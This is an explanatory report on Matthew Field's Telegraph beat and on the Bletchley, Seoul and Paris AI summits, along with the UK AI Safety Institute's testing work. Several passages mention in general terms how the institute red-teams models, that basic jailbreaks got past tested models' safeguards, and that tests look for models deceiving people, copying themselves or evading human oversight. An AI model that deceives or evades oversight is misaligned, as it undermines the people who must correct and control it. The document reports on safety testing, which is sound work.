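# Matthew Field's Telegraph reporting on the Bletchley Park AI summit and the UK AI Safety Institute

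## Matthew Field and Britain's road to the AI summit, up to October 2023

Matthew Field is a senior technology reporter at The Telegraph, a British daily newspaper. He covers subjects including artificial intelligence and UK technology policy, and reported on the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the summit at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Ministers, company heads and researchers spent two days there discussing the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. The governments present agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on those dangers, and Britain launched a state body to test AI models, now called the AI Security Institute. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025.

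None of Field's articles on the summits or the institute were available for this report, so it describes the events on his beat but cannot assess how he covered them.

### Field's career

The fullest public profile of Field is in the Tonbridge Society's *OT Graduates and Professionals Networking Event*, a notice from his old school for an alumni evening in March 2026. It lists his subjects as social media, AI, Big Tech, technology policy, online safety, and British start-ups and venture capital. He read English at Bristol and took a master's degree in newspaper journalism at City in London. He then covered local and London mayoral elections as a freelance and worked as a news reporter at Legal Business. By March 2026 he had been at The Telegraph for nine years, so he joined around 2017. He first reviewed consumer technology there, then covered the large technology companies.

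He seems to have joined the staff a year later. In March 2018 The Telegraph opened a desk called Technology Intelligence, with a five-person office in Silicon Valley. BusinessCloud's *The Telegraph launches Technology Intelligence venture* (2018) quotes Allister Heath, editor of The Sunday Telegraph, explaining that technology had stopped being about devices and become "the story of everything". Charlotte Tobitt's *Telegraph announces six new hires for technology team* then named Field as one of the desk's new reporters and described him as a former freelance technology journalist. He most likely first wrote for the paper as a freelance.

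AI was not Field's subject at that stage. Roxhill Media, which keeps a database of journalists, described his beat as consumer technology in an undated list of the desk's staff, and his colleague Joseph Archer's as AI and robotics. It is unclear when Field began covering AI.

He is a different person from Matt Field of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, an American magazine. That Field writes about disruptive technologies and cyber security, so a search for either man easily turns up the other's work.

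### Four terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model drops out of the category when better ones arrive. British officials first used a broader term, "foundation model", for the large general systems behind products like ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A tester might set a model a hacking challenge, run it many times and count the successes. In the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026, the institute explained that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. It does this because a test with every filter running measures the filters as much as the model, and a determined user may get round the filters.

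*Misuse* is harm done by people using AI, for example in a cyberattack or in developing a weapon. One discussion on the summit's first day was devoted to it, and the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) list that discussion first.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending harm, for example if a system continues a task its operators gave it after they want it to stop. To limit misuse, a developer can restrict who uses a model and what it will help with, but those restrictions do little if the model itself is the problem. Control then depends on whether its developers understand the model well enough to predict its behaviour and can still shut it down. In 2023 this danger was still largely a forecast, which partly explains the arguments before the summit.

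### From a taskforce to a summit

In April 2023, before the summit, Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, mainly to accelerate Britain's capability in foundation models. The government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, mentioned safety as a quality of the AI that Britain would build and adopt. The £100 million came on top of £900 million that the Budget had set aside for computing power.

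The emphasis changed on 7 June, when Sunak, in Washington for talks with President Joe Biden, said that Britain would host a summit on AI that autumn. According to the Manila Bulletin's *UK to host world's first AI summit* (2023), the aim was for countries to agree a common approach to limiting AI's potential "doomsday risks" while making use of its promise. G7 leaders had already called for action at their meeting in Japan. Sunak's spokesman said that the summit would gather "like-minded countries" to shape a regulatory response. In the same month Sunak pitched Britain as a leader in AI safety, saying he wanted it to be "not just the intellectual home, but the geographical home" of the effort, as Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023) later reported.

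The technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth also became the taskforce's chair in June. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* describes the taskforce's work quite differently from the April description. The taskforce would look at the risks of AI, carry out safety research and help to develop international "guardrails", such as shared safety standards. Ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, by delegating authority to Hogarth and his team so that they could take decisions quickly.

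Expectations for the summit fell almost at once. On 4 July Sunak told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the House of Commons select committees, that the summit was "about just bringing people together". Hayward (2023), in *Sunak lowers expectations for global AI regulation*, took this as a retreat. Sunak was promising less than the regulatory response his spokesman had described four weeks earlier.

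On 10 August the government chose two people to prepare the event. Matt Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people starting technology companies, and had helped to design the taskforce that spring. Jonathan Black was a former senior diplomat and deputy national security adviser. They had under three months to rally political leaders, companies and experts. The law firm Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) listed what was still undecided that day. The summit had no final date or guest list, and it was unclear who in government was in charge or what concrete result the meeting should produce. The government also had not settled how the agenda would fit with its allies' work, or whether civil society groups and China would take part.

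Over five months, meanwhile, the taskforce shifted from building up national capability to focusing on the risks of the most advanced models. LBC's *Turing Prize laureate and GCHQ boss join Sunak’s AI taskforce* (2023) reported on 7 September that it would now concentrate on frontier AI. Its new recruits included a winner of computer science's highest award and the head of Britain's signals intelligence agency. Five days later Hogarth gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) lists him as chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, the body's new name.

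### Catastrophe and present harm

Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that in October Sunak pressed the nations at the summit to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". On 26 October he announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to succeed the taskforce.

Matthew Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government think tank, described a turbulent run-up in which critics attacked the summit for "a narrow cast list and a doom-laden focus". The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?* quoted a similar doubt about whether a "narrowly focused and hastily organised" meeting could achieve much. The complaints about the guests and the agenda are connected, because people who study or suffer from unfair automated decisions mostly don't build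 frontier models, and a meeting that leaves them out will probably spend little time on their concerns.

The best case for putting present harms first rests on evidence. A biased hiring tool or a fraud carried out with a cloned voice has victims now. A government can count them, write a rule and see whether the rule helps. Forecasts of catastrophe can't be checked this way, or can be checked only when it is too late. Some people also suspect companies' motives, since a company may be more comfortable discussing what its future products might do than answering for what its current ones are doing.

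Defenders of Sunak's agenda can reply that some harms are irreversible. A government can compensate the victims of a biased hiring tool, late and imperfectly, but it cannot undo a pandemic that someone engineered with a model's help. Courts and regulators also have experience of discrimination and fraud, whereas no established body had the job of testing frontier models. The institute that Sunak announced was the first of its kind in the world. Dangers that cross borders are also a sensible topic for an international meeting.

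How much these positions conflict depends on which resources are scarce. Skill in testing models is useful for both kinds of harm, but time on a two-day agenda and a minister's attention are harder to share. The taskforce's remit narrowed between April and September, which gives the critics some support. But the taskforce was only one body, so this does not establish that the government as a whole had stopped dealing with present harms.

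Some of the hostility may have had little to do with AI. After the summit, Ciaran Martin defended it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, arguing that it had moved the world forward "for all the carping". He thought Britain's reputation had suffered so much in recent years that almost any announcement by its ministers met "a torrent of cynicism". If he is right, the amount of criticism in October is a poor guide to its merits. Gill took the detractors seriously but still gave Sunak credit for trying to lead.

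### Whether to invite China

In June the spokesman used the phrase "like-minded countries", which did not suggest that China would be invited. By August its attendance was an open question, and the issue remained contentious up to the summit.

The case for inviting China is that it is one of the few countries able to build advanced AI. A safety standard that excludes Chinese developers covers only part of the danger and gives everyone else a reason to cut corners for fear of falling behind. Harm from misuse or loss of control would also cross borders. A pathogen designed with a Chinese model would be as dangerous in London as one designed with an American model. The Chinese government also has its own reasons not to want a system it cannot stop.

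But China is a strategic rival of Britain and its closest allies, and its government uses AI to watch its citizens. Having a rival at the summit makes it harder to talk frankly about how models fail or how an attacker might exploit them. Taking part also gives China standing as a responsible rule-maker, with no assurance that it will follow the rules. Any text that both the US and China can sign is likely to be vague.

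Whether the case for or against inviting China is stronger depends on the summit's purpose. Allies drafting detailed rules together would have had good reason to start without China. A general statement that AI could do catastrophic harm would not require sharing secrets, and it would carry much less weight without the support of the second AI power. Between June and October, Sunak moved from detailed rules towards a general statement, which strengthened the case for inviting China. But a Chinese signature on such a statement would commit Beijing to very little.

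China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, and signed the Bletchley Declaration. Gill wrote the following week, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, that Sunak appeared to have got through the controversy. He noted that Elon Musk, one of the summit's most prominent guests, had called China's involvement "essential".

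## The Bletchley Park summit, November 2023

Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), a newsletter from a group that wants the public to have more say over data and AI, mentions two Telegraph stories from around the time of the summit. One was about Sunak's plan for a government chatbot to help people pay taxes and access their pensions. In the other, the Labour MP Peter Kyle said that AI would have saved his mother from lung cancer. The newsletter gives no bylines, so it is unclear whether Field wrote either story.

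The summit brought about 150 people to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, according to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Every government present signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. On the second day, a smaller group of governments agreed a statement with AI companies on testing new models.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. Some reports got this slightly wrong, such as The Week's *When Rishi met Elon*, which counted the EU as one of 28 governments. New Zealand joined in October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU.

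The signatories' definition of frontier AI covered general-purpose models and also some narrower systems with dangerous capabilities. They worried about people misusing these models and about models acting in ways nobody intended, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also feared that frontier AI could amplify disinformation. They said the problem was partly that nobody fully understands the models' capabilities, which are therefore hard to predict. The governments acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", wording Sunak had pressed for in October.

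The declaration also covered present harms. The governments noted that AI was already used in housing, employment and justice, and said that bias, privacy and fairness needed urgent attention. But on these subjects they mostly welcomed work under way elsewhere, and reserved their joint programme for frontier AI.

Under that modest programme, the governments would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. Each would develop its own policies, which might differ from the others', and they would cooperate "as appropriate". They would also support an international network of safety research and meet again in 2024. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

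The declaration is not binding. It has no deadlines, inspections or penalties, and each government decides for itself what is appropriate. Matt Clifford, one of the summit's two organisers, told MPs on 8 November that it was not a treaty and created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). He also acknowledged that the organisers had had to keep it fairly general.

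The countries did agree on one definite piece of work, a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would chair it. Clifford cautiously compared it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Each country would nominate experts, mostly academics without large commercial interests, to assess existing research without recommending policy. Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP on the committee, asked whether the report would be out of date before 28 countries had agreed it. Clifford replied that this was why the organisers had pushed to hold the next summit in six months instead of a year. He expected the next generation of models at about the same time.

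### The testing agreement

Clifford told MPs that governments should test models themselves because companies didn't know enough about the most serious cyber and biological threats to test for them properly, and were under growing pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, but no significant competitor had a similar chatbot then. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected companies to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models due in 2024. After spending that much, a company would find it expensive to delay a release for months.

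Ten countries and the EU joined the agreement set out in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

Nine companies took part. The official statement lists ten names, but two are Google and Google DeepMind, which Google owns. The others are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. This matches Clifford's account that the organisers invited nine developers and all nine signed up. Seven had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the organisers added xAI and Mistral, a young French company.

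The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) and The Week both reported eight companies. They probably left out xAI, as another law firm, Pinsent Masons, did in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. Its list otherwise matches the official one and comes to eight companies if Google is counted once.

The governments agreed to take a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, both before and after release. The tests were to cover dangers to national security, public safety and society. Governments planned to pay for public testing teams, share results where it was safe, and work towards common standards. Britain's new institute was to have its tests ready for the models due the following year.

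The companies' commitments are less clear. In the statement they recognised the importance of working with governments on testing and acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release, but they did not explicitly agree to hand over a model. The UK Government's summary as chair records a firmer promise to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. Clifford told MPs that the statement itself contained an agreement to provide access before release. The published wording is weaker than that, though perhaps everyone in the room understood it as he did.

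The statement also does not specify what should happen if a model fails a test. A government could find a dangerous capability and warn the developer, but the agreement gave it no power to stop the release.

Clifford explained that access meant testing a model in whatever form the public would get it. Testers would use a chatbot if that was all a company offered, but if customers could fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), the testers would need to do that too, because fine-tuning can make a harmless model dangerous. Britain was not asking for a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. The developers would not use the testers' questions to train later models, so an official could ask about a weapon without teaching the next model anything about it.

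UKTN (2023), a technology news site, reported that it was unclear on the day whether any of this was compulsory, and that Labour had promised to make independent testing before release a legal requirement if it won power. Clifford settled the question six days later when he told MPs that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had joined in good faith. The models due in 2024 would be the first test of their good faith.

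### China's part in the summit

China took part fully on the first day, after the long dispute over whether to invite it. On the second day the summit split into two meetings. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired one for ministers from all 28 countries, where China backed the science report. Sunak chaired the other, on testing, which China did not attend.

Bell asked Clifford whether China had refused to sign up to testing. Clifford said there had been no disagreement, because the organisers had always planned that session for "like-minded" countries only. He argued that such intrusive testing depends on long-standing cooperation over security, which Britain does not have with China. He also said that Chinese and western AI companies were "in two separate universes", because the Chinese companies had no customers outside China and the western ones had none inside it.

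The security argument is stronger than the one about separate markets, since someone who tests whether a model can plan a cyberattack may learn how to use it for one. Bell pointed out that the markets could change. They also matter much less when a developer publishes a model openly, since anyone can then download it. Clifford himself told the committee that opponents of open release worry about this because the developer cannot take the model back.

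He thought China's controls on its own companies were already stricter than anything in the west, partly because a state without free speech has to restrict what a chatbot can tell people. That is only limited reassurance, because rules designed to suppress political speech don't necessarily stop a model from helping with a biological attack.

China's signature still mattered. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) pointed out that some people had opposed inviting China and others had thought an agreement with it impossible. He said that a serious strategy "has to begin with engaging all the world's leading AI powers". The summit did begin that engagement, though its most practical agreement covered no Chinese company. In the TIME article *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall (2023) also thought China's involvement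 was important but saw unanswered questions about its cooperation with the United States.

### Sunak's conversation with Musk

On the evening of 2 November, Sunak interviewed Musk in public. According to The Week, Musk predicted that AI would end work and warned about humanoid robots. Sunak raised a more immediate danger, deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video or audio of real people.

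Sunak's interview with Musk drew criticism even before it took place. PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"* quoted specialists who also called the plan "undemocratic". Afterwards, Connected by Data complained that the interview had overshadowed whatever the summit had achieved. Sunak's roles also conflicted awkwardly. His institute was supposed to test models from several companies, including one Musk owned, and he interviewed Musk on the day those companies joined the testing agreement.

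### Verdicts at the time

Clifford told MPs that in the summer the organisers would probably have been content just to put AI safety on the international agenda. They came away with the declaration, the science report, the testing agreement and two more summits, in South Korea and France, which he placed at the upper end of their hopes. Clifford was defending his own work, but the summit did produce these outcomes. Sunak went much further, claiming that they would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". Gill, at the Institute for Government, also considered the summit a success for Sunak, though he doubted that voters would notice.

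Three leading AI companies had already agreed in the summer to give Britain access to their models, and Clifford said that officials were still negotiating the detailed contracts. The summit's testing agreement mainly added the other six companies and the support of other governments. That is a real gain, but a smaller one than the word "landmark", which both Sunak and Clifford used, suggests.

Many critics objected to the choice of participants. Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group organised an open letter, with more than 100 signatories, calling for workers, communities and civil society to have a say. Headlines collected in the newsletter include one from New Scientist in which critics dismissed the summit as a "photo opportunity" and one from The Guardian describing Sunak's plan as having "no teeth". In King's College London's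 *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Peta Masters worried about the companies' influence because leading developers have an interest in mystifying non-specialists.

The organisers responded to some of these criticisms. Emran Mian, a senior official at the technology department, told the committee that people had "massively oversold" the divide between those worried about present harms and those worried about future ones. Clifford described a demonstration at the summit in which a model gave less ambitious advice to someone who seemed to be working class. He also rejected the charge that large companies had captured the process, because the testing applied to them and not to small firms that build products on their models. The demonstration is a fair reply to the claim that the summit ignored bias, but a weaker reply to groups such as trade unions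 that wanted a part in the decisions, because it did not give them one.

The complaint about regulation was harder to answer, partly because people at the summit had made it too. According to the UK Government's summary, several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need to become legally binding. Some suggested that, in certain circumstances, developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it. The participants left these ideas for later summits. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called voluntary commitments good but warned that they "will not be meaningful without more accountability", in a statement that the UK Government (2023) included in its own press release.

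Five days after the summit, the King's Speech set out the government's plans for legislation, which included no AI bill. When members of the committee pressed Mian on this the next day, he said ministers had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, replied that it would be a remarkable coincidence if no regulator's powers needed changing. He compared Britain with the United States, where President Biden had just issued a detailed executive order on AI. He also asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes from disrupting an election, a danger Sunak had raised with Musk, but Mian could not tell him.

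## The AI Safety Institute and the Seoul summit, November 2023 to the end of 2024

The Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the change made the taskforce permanent, and the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind had agreed to be partners. The institute would also have to test Google DeepMind's models.

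The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute the taskforce's research and testing work but kept its other two jobs inside the department. These were finding uses for AI in public services and building up Britain's own AI capability, which had been the taskforce's main purpose in April. Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair. The government promised to keep funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The American institute, founded the same week, had far less to spend, receiving $10 million in March 2024.

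### A tester without powers

The department gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its three functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The third function existed partly because competition law and trade secrets limit what AI companies can tell each other, so a trusted go-between could be useful.

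The government tested models itself partly because the companies had limited knowledge of security threats, and partly because most testing took place inside the companies and nobody outside could verify the results.

But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute was "not a regulator". It would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. This was partly because testers can underestimate a model, for example if they haven't found the right way to prompt it, so an official pass could give false assurance.

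This is a good argument against certifying models as safe, but a weaker one against a power to block dangerous ones. If testers see a model help with a serious attack, they have found a real danger, even if they missed others. Governments would still need a threshold for blocking a model, and in 2023 none had worked out how much help with an attack was too much.

The other part was policy. Newswav (2023), a news aggregator, carried a report in which Sunak said at Bletchley that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, but that for now it was better to move quickly without laws. Hogarth gave a similar explanation the following May in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), warning that premature or overly broad regulation could damage innovation. Ministers wanted to understand the technology before legislating, and in the meantime the institute could only advise.

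### Recruiting the testers

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department had one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the technology secretary. Hogarth (2024) reported in *Third progress report* that the institute had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and was aiming for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. In May it had just over 30. At that pace it would have finished the year with about 45, a little short of the target.

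Hogarth's main measure of progress was the team's combined years of experience with frontier AI, which rose from 150 to 168 between November and January. This is a reasonable way to track hiring, but it doesn't show whether the tests are any good. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, became research directors. Jade Leung came from OpenAI and became chief technology officer in May. The team also lost David Krueger, who had helped set up the taskforce and went back to academia. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October, agreed to collaborate in some other way instead.

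Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he made the move because coordination on AI is important and gets too few resources. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) added that researchers in government can look for dangers without the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. Their employer had no such conflicts, but several of the leaders had recently worked for companies they were now testing, and the government also hoped to borrow staff from those companies. People with the necessary skills would have been hard to find anywhere else.

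### How a test works

Once a developer has given the institute access to a model, the testers choose which dangers to look for. In February 2024 Hogarth listed four areas:

- misuse, meaning chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks
- effects on individuals and society
- autonomous systems, including whether a model can copy itself, deceive people or build more powerful models
- safeguards, meaning how well a model's protections hold up when someone tries to get round them

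The institute used four main methods, which James (2024) listed for other public servants in *AI Safety Institute's approach to evaluations*. Automated assessment needs the fewest resources: software puts a large set of questions to the model and scores the answers. In red-teaming, experts try to make the model do something it shouldn't. A human uplift study compares how well people carry out a task with and without the model's help. This is the most direct test of misuse risk, because a model that recites textbook facts may add little to what an attacker could find anyway. In an agent evaluation, testers give the model tools and a task with many steps, then see how far it gets.

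Outside specialists helped build the tests. The AI Safety Institute (2024) counted 22 partner organisations that February. In May it released Inspect, its evaluation software, so that companies, universities and other governments could use it free of charge.

The results can go to the developer, ministers, regulators, other governments and the public. The government planned to share them where it was safe, which leaves the institute a lot of discretion. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but it means the public often cannot tell what the institute found or whether the developer acted on it.

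### The first published results

On 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit, the institute published results from tests it had run in April on models already available to the public. Villegas (2024), in *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to dangerous prompts, UK Government finds*, reported that there were five models. Developers have long since replaced them, so the results are out of date, but the test design is still a useful example.

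The AI Safety Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) describes three measurements: whether a model went along with a harmful request (compliance), answered a question accurately (correctness), and finished a task such as a coding challenge (completion). Measuring these separately makes sense because a model that agrees to help with a weapon but gets the chemistry wrong is less dangerous than one that gets it right. In some cases another language model graded the answers, which makes it practical to mark far more of them. Where necessary, the testers compared its marks with those of human graders on a sample of answers, an important check because an AI grader can make mistakes.

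The clearest finding was that even basic jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's protections, worked on the models. Some models gave harmful answers without a dedicated attempt to trick them. The models could supply knowledge with both good and harmful uses in some fields, but struggled in others.

The exercise covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, but left out effects on society, the remaining area on Hogarth's list. The omission gives some support to the critics at Bletchley who feared that present harms would get lower priority. But it was only one exercise, and Summerfield had led the work on society for only a few months.

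Hogarth was already more concerned about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. He compared the existing danger to a more advanced, uncensored search engine, but thought agents might help attackers do things they otherwise couldn't. The institute built its own agents, which by May ranked in the top three on GAIA, a public test of general AI assistants. Testers need good agents because a model connected to poor tools will look less capable than it is.

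### Which companies gave access

The main criticism of the institute was that it could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. This arrangement dated from before the summit. According to a TIME feature carried by Magzter, an online newsstand, Sunak met the heads of three AI companies in 2023 and got each of them to agree to access before release. The public version was vaguer. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access", but that it was unclear what they would share. The companies had made this promise to the taskforce, and when the institute replaced it, the government could only say that it would seek the same access again.

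By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before release and had access to Google's unreleased Gemini Ultra. But the companies were getting impatient. The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, summarising a Financial Times report, said Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta wanted to know how long tests would take and what would happen if the testers found a risk. The Bletchley agreement had left the second question open.

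In April, Politico reported that many AI companies had still not given access to their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said that many were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common rules. This was probably partly true, since companies would not want to put the same model through two different tests, but it was also a convenient reason to wait.

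Hogarth replied in the AI Safety Institute's May report that the leading companies had shown "real engagement" with testing before release. He confirmed that the institute had tested one frontier model before its developer deployed it, as the chancellor had announced in the Budget, and promised to share more later. He did not name the model or say which companies had held back.

The record improved later in the year, when the British and American institutes published joint tests of two models they had examined before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. Officials said the British institute had tested 16 models in its first year, including one from OpenAI, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. That total doesn't show how many it tested before release, because it also tested models already on the market.

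The three companies that made the original promise had each given the institute access to at least one unreleased model by the end of 2024. It is much less clear what the other companies at Bletchley did, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI. The government was no more forthcoming in January 2026, when an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given access to their latest models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the technology department that it "does not give a running commentary" on testing.

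The critics were right that access depended on companies' goodwill, but goodwill did produce some access within months, and legislation could hardly have worked that quickly. Goodwill could not provide access to every important model, and public information did not show which companies had refused. The institute also had a reason to avoid embarrassing companies, because it would need their cooperation again. Labour had promised to make testing compulsory and won the election in July 2024, but according to MLex's headline on the institute's first year, statutory powers were still to come.

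### What Seoul added

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was smaller than Bletchley and held partly online. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, called it a "mini summit" and judged that it had kept up the momentum.

The Seoul summit's most important result was that 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure their models' risks and which risks they would consider "intolerable". They also promised to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not bring its risks below an intolerable level. This filled a gap in the Bletchley agreement, at least on paper. Including development was sensible because a dangerous model can do damage before its release if someone steals it or it acts in ways its developer cannot control.

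The weakness is that each company sets its own limit and judges whether it has crossed it. A company could set the limit so high that no model would reach it, or raise it when a competitor gets ahead. Publishing the frameworks helps a little, since outsiders can compare them and notice changes. But the promises were voluntary, as the Associated Press' *AI companies pledge to develop tech safely at AI summit* (2024) reported. A longer version on SecurityWeek added that companies had made "lofty-sounding but non-binding" commitments before.

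The list of companies was broader than at Bletchley. According to KEYT, an American television station, it included Samsung, IBM, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu, a Chinese developer. Zhipu's signature was a modest advance, because no Chinese company had joined the Bletchley testing agreement. The Chinese government had signed the Bletchley Declaration but was not among the 27 countries that, with the EU, adopted the ministers' statement in Seoul.

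That statement was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration about what would make a model dangerous. eNCA's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* quotes two examples: a model that helped people outside any government to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that could "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. The British institute was already testing in both areas.

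The week before Seoul, Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version of the international science report that the countries had commissioned at Bletchley. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN had taken part, and the institute had provided the staff to coordinate them. The interim version took about six months, less time than Aaron Bell had feared when he questioned Matt Clifford in Parliament.

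### The network of institutes

In Seoul, the leaders of the EU and the ten countries that had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley agreed to build a network of public AI safety institutes. Britain had already started work on this through separate agreements with the United States in April and Canada on the eve of the summit. It also announced an office in San Francisco to work more closely with the Americans and recruit there.

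Hogarth hoped the network would divide up the research and make it simpler for companies to deal with several governments. If the institutes agreed on common tests, companies could also no longer use the excuse Clegg had offered in April.

The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, when its members were at different stages of setting up their institutes. Japan had opened its institute in February, and Singapore had turned an existing research centre into one in May. Canada and South Korea founded theirs the same month as the meeting. France created its institute in January 2025, and Australia announced one in November 2025.

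The members' powers also differed. The EU's member was its AI Office, which the AI Act empowers to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The British institute had more experience of testing than most of the others, but it could only ask developers for information and access to their models.

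## The Paris summit, the renaming and the institute's work, 2025 to December 2026

France and India chaired the third summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came, compared with about 150 at Bletchley. The French hosts had replaced "Safety" in the title with "Action", and much of the programme dealt with investment, jobs and energy. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, described this as a turn to "boosterism" that left the risks unchanged. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Yoshua Bengio's team had published the first full edition of its international science report less than two weeks earlier, so the delegates had recent material on the dangers.

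### Why Britain did not sign in Paris

Fifty-eight countries, including France, China and India, signed a closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It supported wider access to the technology, fair labour markets and less concentration among AI companies, as well as safety. Britain and the United States refused to sign.

The government gave two main reasons for not signing. According to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*, a spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but thought it offered too little "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* quoted a blunter explanation from a spokesman for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, who said Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in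 UK national interests".

The complaint about clarity is hard to accept as stated, because the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain drafted and promoted, was also general and committed its signatories to little. The complaint about security is more convincing, because the Bletchley text had at least named cyberattacks and biotechnology as particular concerns, and Britain had built an institute to study them.

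Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington. Downing Street denied it, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), and Starmer's spokesman said he was not aware of the American reasons. The American objection seems to have been different from Britain's. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain complained that the statement did too little about security. It also signed two narrower agreements in Paris, on sustainable AI and on cybersecurity. Britain may still have wanted to please the new American administration, since a government would be unlikely to admit such a motive.

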